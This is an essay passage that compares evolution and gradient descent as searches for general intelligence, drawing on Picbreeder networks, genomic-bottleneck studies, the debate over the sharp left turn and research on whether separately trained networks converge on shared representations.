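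Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring to choose from next. Visitors built on one another's discoveries and had no set target. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are practically identical, but the networks produce them in very different ways. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes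 the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final picture, and changing any weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

They call the trained network's internal pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the face separately, although one calculation would do for both. It is entangled because features that should be independent change together. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

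Kumar and colleagues offer GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a possible example. It could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned addition separately for different things. Its successor, GPT-4, got both right. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4 had one general method of adding or just more special cases.

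The skulls clearly show two searches reaching the same capability with different representations. They are stronger evidence about what each network could learn next than about generalisation. The training data covered every pixel, so the trained network never received an input it hadn't seen, and it drew the skull perfectly. Its disordered representation matters only when something changes the network. A few mutations could turn the bred skull into a new face, while the trained one would probably lose its form.

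### What made the difference

The comparison changes more than the search method, as Kumar and colleagues admit. Picbreeder's visitors had no target and kept whatever they found interesting, while gradient descent was used to reproduce one fixed picture. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later pictures inherited it. People also tend to like symmetrical pictures, so the visitors' taste may have encouraged tidy networks.

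Picbreeder used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections, whereas the gradient-trained network had its full size from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that gradient descent could not reproduce the picture at all with NEAT's irregular layout, so they had to rearrange the network into layers.

An earlier experiment suggests that the lack of a target matters more than the search method. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley took Picbreeder images as fixed targets and used NEAT to evolve networks to match them, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This hints that evolution also produces disorderly networks when it has a fixed target, although a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one. Gradient descent without a fixed target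 remains untested, and Kumar and colleagues say nobody has yet established a way to do it.

Natural selection partly resembles each side of the comparison. Like Picbreeder's visitors, it has no target design and builds on whatever already works. But it doesn't favor forms for being interesting, and it keeps a feature only if the feature helps, does little harm or spreads by luck. Whether it would produce tidy networks without people choosing is therefore a separate question.

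Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of human visitors. The agents, which ran on models that can interpret images, chose parents for 20 generations at a time and then published a picture for other agents to build on. They had no target picture, but their instructions told them to evolve images of familiar objects.

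One run produced a skull, cruder than the original. When Earle and colleagues varied the weights of its network one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull. The network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but no single weight controlled a feature as neatly as in the network people had bred. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, calls this "intriguing evidence" that evolution without a fixed goal can produce more robust representations. The evidence comes from a single skull, and Earle and colleagues note that this skull was a different picture and that their use of NEAT could account for some of the difference.

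In the rerun, the agents kept returning to the same few forms and published dozens of slight variations on them. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured shapes like foxes and fishbones, while those on Gemini 3 Pro especially favoured mushrooms. When Earle and colleagues let the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents see their last ten steps instead of one, several runs filled up with drink cans seen from above. The space of possible pictures and the method of mutation stayed the same, so the mushrooms and drink cans were attractors only for particular selectors.

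## What evolution searches over and what gradient descent searches over

Natural selection and gradient descent differ in both how they search and what they change. Natural selection changes the genes that guide how a brain grows, while gradient descent changes the network itself. Many critics of the attractor argument think this second difference matters most.

Animals learn in two loops. In the slow outer loop, natural selection makes one adjustment per generation to the genes that build the brain. In the fast inner loop, each brain learns from experience throughout the animal's life. An ordinary training run has only one automatic loop, in which gradient descent starts from random weights and adjusts them until engineers stop it.

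A genome is far too small to list the connections of a large brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares humans with the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table of all their possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, which would fit in its genome's capacity of about 200 million bits. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing its connections might take 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of thousands of times more than the human genome can hold. The review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of at least a million. The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", and leave much of the detail to experience.

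### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

In the attractor argument, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, so the genome corresponds to a network's weights, and what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to what the trained network learns while running. This mapping predicts that gradient descent may eventually produce a network with its own way of learning, which nobody designed and improves much faster than gradient descent does.

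Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different mapping between evolution and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for a training run, lifetime learning to the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. On this mapping, engineers take evolution's place and will design the learning method themselves, and evolution's record is little evidence of what gradient descent will find.

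The AI researcher Quintin Pope also compares lifetime learning to training, but emphasises the data. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he describes ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of nearly the same system on different experiences. On this view, a network will become more general mainly when its training data becomes broader.

Byrnes supports his mapping with the history of engineering. People who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics, and did not breed generations of flying machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes argues that automatic search is best at designing very complicated programs that need little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, use a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If each candidate learner needed months to train,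 an outer loop could test very few of them.

Byrnes thought the analogy with evolution might still work if gradient descent produced a network that already knows a lot and can also go on learning indefinitely without further changes to its weights. He doubted this would happen, because the two abilities compete during training. A network that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains little by learning to read one. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold the textbook's contents. Byrnes did not expect the successors of GPT-3 to reach AGI, but thought that if they did, they would do so by continuing to update their weights while in use.

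Neither mapping fits current language models perfectly. Engineers wrote the learning method, as Byrnes expected. But language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, using a procedure that nobody wrote. Training starts from random weights, so it has to supply both what evolution gives a newborn brain and what a child then learns.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built a small system that combined evolution with gradient descent. They briefly trained each network in a population with gradient descent, scored it, and let the best networks reproduce. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, plus random noise, so no network passed on anything it had learned.

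One of their tasks was to match living things, such as birds and fish, with their attributes. After 4,000 generations, untrained networks were no better at it than their earliest ancestors, but gradient descent taught them the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without that ancestry. The journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete, and the networks were very small. Still, the outer loop had found networks that learned quickly but had no skill before training, which is roughly what Byrnes thinks evolution found. Searching for networks that learn quickly is a different problem from adjusting the finished network directly.

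### How much selection can learn in a generation

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It* describe the genome as an information bottleneck. All the information that natural selection accumulated for building people had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases. There are four kinds of base, so each takes two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent calculates a correction to each of billions or trillions of weights for every batch of text.

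One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. Selection has halved the possibilities three times, so it has supplied at most three bits. Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995, which says that if each couple has N offspring, the useful information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

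In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that this limit is far too low for species that reproduce sexually. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, sets out MacKay's model to reject it. In the model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

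Suppose G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random. The average genome has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half of the population breeds, the parents average about 5,040, a gain of about 40 good positions in one round of selection. Sex then shuffles the parents' genes and restores most of the variation, so the next round can gain a similar amount. Without sex, copies of the best genomes soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. Worden's figure for humans is 10⁸ bits, which makes √G 10,000 bits per generation.

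Worden objects that the effects of real genes do not simply add up. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions and one enzyme fails, improving the others doesn't help. He admits that his own derivation isn't rigorous. Other theorists side with MacKay on the effect of sex. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the link between the cost of selection and the information gained is very general in asexual populations but fails when genes recombine.

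In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a broader limit. The information gained in a generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 1 or 2 depending on how parents are selected. Weak selection can gain up to N bits for each unit of C, while very strong selection may gain only one, so the "handful of bits" is not a settled law. Hledík and colleagues say earlier limits were so strict because they were derived without accounting for chance.

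Even MacKay's figure is small compared with what a training batch can supply. Gradient descent calculates its billions of corrections from the same batch, so together they can't contain more information than the batch does. Suppose a batch has a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts well enough that each token contains only two bits of information the network couldn't have guessed. The batch then offers two million bits, which is 200 times what MacKay's model allows in a human generation and perhaps a million times what Worden's does.

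The amount of useful information in the human genome is also uncertain. At least 7 per cent of the genome is under selection that removes harmful changes, which suggests about 49 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows why this count is unreliable. In a model where every position affects the value of every other, a random genome of five million bases reaches a local peak after about 17 improvements. Any further change would be harmful, so all five million positions appear to contain useful information, although selection has altered only about 17 of them.

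Under Worden's limit, if brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, the design of any animal's brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain's rapid growth took less than 1 per cent of that time. If Worden is right, the human brain is therefore mostly a larger version of a primate brain, and general intelligence needed little new design once apes existed.

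But a small amount of new design can be hard to find if its parts are useful only together. Worden calculates that among 10,000 people, the chance of anyone having 24 suitable new bits at once is about one in 2,000. His limit therefore suggests that the last step was short, but it doesn't show that the step was easy.

### What a narrow channel favours

Suppose an animal meets 1,000 kinds of situation, and describing a good response to each takes 100 bits. A complete list of responses takes 100,000 bits, while a rule for learning them from experience might take 5,000. A genome with 10,000 spare bits can hold only the rule, but a network that can store ten million bits can hold either. Gradient descent may then settle on the list if it can add entries one at a time.

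Shuvaev and colleagues tested part of this idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights, which reached 98 per cent accuracy. They also trained a "genomic" network with about 2,000 weights to generate the weights of the large one. The generated network scored 94 per cent before any training of its own.

Compression also changed the features the network learned. The main features of the ordinary network resembled templates for particular digits, while those of the generated one were closer to general-purpose edge detectors, as the bottleneck argument predicts. But the generated network then learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network starting from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues had more success with a deeper network trained to recognise objects in photographs and then house numbers. Its first two layers were more useful for the new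 task after passing through the bottleneck, but its last two were worse than random ones.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a clearer difference. Their network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even in the last two digits, the last three, and so on up to the last 40. It is a chain of identical modules, and training determines how each module connects to the next. When gradient descent adjusted these connections directly, the patterns at different links were unrelated. When a small generator network produced the connections, the pattern was nearly the same at every link. With small modules, the generated networks also withstood random damage better.

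Hamidi and colleagues used gradient descent in both cases, so the difference came from what it was adjusting. At least in small networks, a narrow channel favours one reusable mechanism over many separate solutions, though Shuvaev's results show that the mechanism may not be useful for other tasks.

### Stored patterns in current models

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Llama can perform at most about 500 operations in sequence before it produces each token. The large storage capacity and the short computation are part of why they guess that the models of 2024 relied on shallow patterns.

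Both limits are looser than they look. A model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, so it isn't confined to 500 steps. Whether a channel is wide or narrow depends on how much has to pass through it. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, which is roughly 70 times the size of its weights. The model couldn't memorise all of it, so gradient descent was also under pressure to find general rules, though less than evolution was.

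The models of late 2026 are hard to describe as collections of shallow patterns. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

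Claude could not have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had written it. It may have combined many known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but it had to connect them correctly over a very long argument. A wide channel evidently allows deep reasoning as well as stored patterns. We can't tell from the proof whether Claude has one compact method of reasoning or many specialised ones that work well together.

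It also weakens Byrnes's case against fixed networks. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If Claude's did while it worked on the proof, then a fixed network with written notes can build new knowledge on a scale that Byrnes thought unlikely.

### Why did human abilities jump?

Pope uses the two loops to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Soares had predicted that AI would take a "sharp left turn", meaning that its abilities would suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it safe would stop working. Evolution seemed to offer a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change.

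Pope argues that human capabilities jumped because people became able to teach their children, which let some of what they had learned survive and accumulate. Without teaching, nearly all of what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and selection changes them slightly.

Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes

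2 × 20 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.2 billion updates

while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, that still leaves about 120,000 updates' worth, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The calculation assumes that one update to a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection, though Pope thinks it is probably worth more. The figure of one in 10,000 is also an assumption, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because culture would keep pace with genes even if people passed on only one part in 1.2 billion.

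According to Pope, AI developers have no similar reserve to release, because they spend most of their computing power on training one large network instead of splitting it among millions of tiny ones. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to expect their own cars to explode. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects neither to cause as large a jump as culture did.

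Critics dispute his history because animals had ways of passing on what they learned long before people did. Young animals imitate their parents, and in some regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If monkeys could already learn from each other this well, it is puzzling that so much useful learning was still being lost. Perhaps they could already pass on enough, and the change came when ideas began to spread and evolve on their own, which started a new search. People's unusual ability to learn from others could then be a result of living with culture for thousands of generations, rather than the original cause of culture.

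Pope's defenders can reply that imitation is much weaker than speech, because speech can convey why something works. But the critics don't need to show that their own account is right. Pope says we can ignore evolution if we understand why human abilities grew so quickly and know that the same cause is absent from AI. If nobody understands the cause well enough, the first condition isn't met.

The critics also see plenty of waste in AI. When a user explains a new idea to a language model, the idea is usually gone once the user starts a new conversation. Developers can train later models on earlier conversations, but most of what each copy works out is lost, much as most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Reliably keeping what the copies work out might release a reserve like the one Pope thinks culture released.

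### How much the human jump tells us about AI

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. He imagines a world where civilisation developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that people there would surely worry less about AI, so our own history must be some reason for worry. He also asks why the inner loop would have to be billions of times more powerful than the outer one, as in Pope's account, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. And he thinks AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble people working out how to teach other people.

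Pope answered that Mowshowitz's imaginary world is close to impossible. If evolution's wastefulness made a jump almost certain, we would have seen one whether or not optimisation processes in general tend to jump. The jump is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule observing it barely changes their odds. On the factor of billions, Pope replied that he had listed only what it would take to repeat the human jump for the same reasons. He agreed that AI could go wrong in other ways.

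The disagreement is largely about how far to trust Pope's explanation. Suppose the human jump was certain if there is a general tendency to jump or if Pope's explanation is right, and had a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of Pope's explanation should then give the jump a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 without a general tendency, so the jump raises the odds in favour of the tendency by a factor of 1/0.73, or about 1.4. For someone who is only 20 per cent sure, the probability is 0.28 and the odds rise by a factor of about 3.6. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is evidence for a general tendency, but it is modest evidence, even for people who doubt Pope's explanation.

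Pope's account is not an argument against the attractor itself. But if people owe most of their breadth to accumulated culture, a network would need a comparable supply of things to learn to reach general intelligence.

### Inherited intelligence

Language models get that supply from their training text, which records how people reason, argue, calculate and correct their mistakes. The models' abilities are therefore more like a trait inherited from an ancestor than one that evolved separately, as octopus intelligence did.

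The inheritance is indirect, since the model is trained on what people wrote and not on their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an actor doesn't have to be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. A model may likewise acquire human abilities while using very different algorithms, though predicting people well takes considerable intelligence of some kind.

Human mathematicians inherit most of their mathematics too, and nobody raised without culture would have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge both started from what they had inherited. Alpöge also guided the approach, although Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

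The abilities of current systems are also becoming broader. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent. The best systems still fail at most of these projects, but they solve problems in many fields, including some that no human expert had solved.

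This strongly supports the conclusion of the capability half of the attractor argument, that gradient descent can reach general intelligence if engineers push it far enough. It gives much weaker support to the reasoning behind that conclusion. The argument predicted success on the grounds that general intelligence attracts any strong local search, but the same success would be likely if gradient descent were simply very good at absorbing abilities that people had already written down, a source evolution didn't have.

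Systems trained without human examples are better evidence on this point. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and soon played all three games better than any person. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, then came to play some new ones more often. Gradient descent can clearly reach great skill without human examples, and can find some of the same solutions as people.

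But these games are unusually favourable. The rules always determine the result, so training can distinguish better play from worse. Mathematics has a similar advantage when a computer can check proofs, but there is no test as quick and reliable for a military strategy or a new scientific theory. Engineers also gave AlphaZero a hand-written procedure for looking ahead, so gradient descent did not have to discover planning. They trained a separate network for each game, so the one that mastered chess could not play Go.

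## Whether separately trained networks form the same representations

AlphaGo Zero and human Go players arrived at some of the same moves, but they may have encoded the board quite differently. Researchers have studied, mostly in image and language models, whether separately trained networks form similar representations, meaning similar patterns of internal activity for the same inputs. If they do, and if brains share those patterns, then evolution and gradient descent have found some of the same structure.

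### How to compare two networks

When a network receives a photograph, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, one for each neuron. We can't compare two networks' lists directly, because one layer may have 768 neurons and the other 4,096, and the twelfth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other. Even two networks with the same design usually put the same information in different neurons if they start from different random weights.

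Researchers avoid this problem by comparing relations between inputs. They give both networks the same items and work out which items produce similar activity in each. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity within each network, and a bus produces quite different activity, then both networks relate those three items in the same way, whatever their individual neurons do.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all of these relations at once. Suppose each network receives n items. We first subtract the network's average response from each of its responses. Then, for every pair of items, we multiply the two responses neuron by neuron and add up the products. This gives a table K of n × n similarities for each network, and

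CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only a small part of the table. For each item, we list the k items with the most similar activity in network A and do the same for network B. The score is the number of items on both lists divided by k, averaged over all items.

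Suppose two networks have one neuron each, and five pictures produce the activity in the table. We use k = 2.

| Picture | Activity in A | Activity in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 6 | dog, cat | bus, car | 0 |
| Car | 8 | 9 | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 |
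| Bus | 10 | 8 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. They disagree only about the horse, which B places with the vehicles, perhaps because people ride all three. With so few pictures to choose from, two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1), or 0.5, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. CKA for the same data is 0.83.

The two measures can also disagree. If A's activity for the car and the bus rose to 800 and 1,000, every picture would keep the same two neighbours, so the old and new versions of A would have a neighbour score of 1. Their CKA would be 0.94, because CKA also depends on how far apart the pictures are.

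### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either might work out what that world is like.

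Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using nearest neighbours among photographs of places. Models that did well on a standard set of vision tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models trained only on text, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

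The highest score was only 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

They suggested three pressures towards convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. And deep networks favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. The training method may matter too. Ziyin and Chuang show in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that, for a simplified kind of network, stochastic gradient descent finds matching representations even though most of the equally good solutions don't match.

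Huh and colleagues also described limits to their hypothesis. Two models can't converge fully if they have access to different information, and no picture conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Systems built for one narrow purpose may also do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality.

Some critics accept the measurements but reject the philosophical interpretation. *Reality and Practice* points out that in Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument, models converge on a statistic describing which observations tend to occur together in the data. Models could agree on that statistic because they learned from similar records of the world, even if those records were misleading.

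### Correcting for the size of the network

Two untrained networks have learned nothing, so a good measure should find no learned similarity between them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures fail this test, and fail it more badly for larger networks.

One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. If a layer has many neurons and the test includes few items, chance resemblances add up instead of cancelling out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the CKA that chance produces. For two layers of d neurons whose activity is pure noise, tested on n items, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA could rise with size even if they had learned nothing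 in common. If the test instead compares each item's k nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. The more comparisons there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

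Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that almost every picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the results exceed. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

Suppose two small models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large models score 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the large models look more similar only before calibration.

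Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the original study. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in the relations between things. It is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on the whole layout would also agree on neighbours.

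Shi and colleagues think it is too early to reject convergence on the overall layout. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They traced this reversal to the search for the best-matching layers, because the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it need not be the pair that matches best. When they compared the middle layers, or the last layers, without searching, calibration no longer reversed the trend in any of four model families. But there were only three LLaMA-1 models, and other technical choices mattered just as much. In another family, rescaling the activity differently changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. Because these results change sign so easily, they are weak evidence for either hypothesis.

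Researchers agree more about distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave less weight to a shared neighbour when two models disagreed about its distance. The calibrated score fell to 5.8 per cent of its original level when the weighting was set so that a 1 per cent difference in distance cut a neighbour's weight to about 37 per cent.

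You et al. also argued that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that more capable models shared more of the links. Shi et al. replied that such a tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Those links made up about 88 per cent of the ones that models shared, so comparing the trees mostly measures local agreement.

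### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a sports car may be the only other vehicles. Two models will then agree even if they organise cars differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With far more pictures, the car's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car.

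The table gives the neighbour scores for one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pictures | 15 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The lower scores are still thousands of times what chance would produce. But Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance isn't enough, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Agreement stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of a fixed number of pictures. One per cent of 15 million pictures is 150,000, so this shows that the models agree on broad categories, such as vehicles, but not on which cars are most alike.

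Larger collections lower the scores less when the two models are of the same type. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each time the collection doubled in size, the typical score between a vision model and a language model fell by about a third, and the score between two vision models fell by about 14 per cent. The score between language models that differed only in their random starting weights hardly fell. Networks made in more similar ways agreed on finer detail.

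Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still agree more with vision models. The trend disappeared with a million pictures and ten neighbours. They then tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, on the original 1,024 pictures. Agreement levelled off among models that did better on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, although the trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting text. Longer captions improved agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words, so missing description can't fully explain the gap.

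According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger's team contacted the original authors before publishing, and Maria Brbić called their response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four original authors, for engaging openly with their disagreements. It is not clear from either account which criticisms the original authors accept.

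### Similar inputs, different reasoning

Two networks can have similar representations but use them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis may need an analysis based on tasks, because similarity alone can't establish what a network represents. Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined how 16 language models go from representation to answer on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

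Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first use the model's activity to predict, better than chance, whether it would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that the models encode questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If networks converged because they were all getting reality right, they should be more alike on the problems they get right. Mathematics problems did show that pattern, with a CKA of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so the models that succeed have to work alike.

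Usama and Chang's most surprising result was that untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. They take this to mean that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture, but some may also come from the measure. Their main scores are uncalibrated, and 800 problems are few for layers with thousands of neurons, so chance could inflate the scores by different amounts at different layers. Calibrated scores would make the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 easier to interpret.

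In another experiment, which didn't depend on CKA, they trained a classifier on one model's activity to predict whether that model's answer was correct, then used it on other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always predicting the more common outcome. When they removed this information from a model's activity, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of its answers changed. The models therefore shared a weak signal about whether they were right, but their answers mostly didn't depend on it.

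### Comparing networks with brains

Gradient descent trained all of these networks, so their similarities aren't evidence of what a different search would find. The Picbreeder skulls came from two different searches, but that comparison covers only one picture. Comparing brains with trained networks is the closest thing to a larger comparison of what evolution and gradient descent produce.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or for food, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models. After correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84, which is roughly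 the highest the method could produce.

Volunteers found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most widely shared ones. The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by the kind of object they showed. Architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which models had more of the shared dimensions. But models with more of them were better at predicting how people judge similarity and the activity of neurons in a part of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects.

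Untrained networks scored close to zero on this measure. This counts against the idea that architecture alone produces the agreement, at least in vision, and suggests that a measure corrected for chance can distinguish learned similarity from similarity that exists without training. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to that model's overall pattern of similarities as the shared dimensions did.

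Other comparisons give mixed results. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares vision models with scans of human brains. The models that generalised better were also more similar to one another and to the visual cortex. But in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Bosch, Sommers and colleagues cite evidence that better performance doesn't always bring a closer match with the brain. They add that models rarely capture everything that different people's brains have in common.

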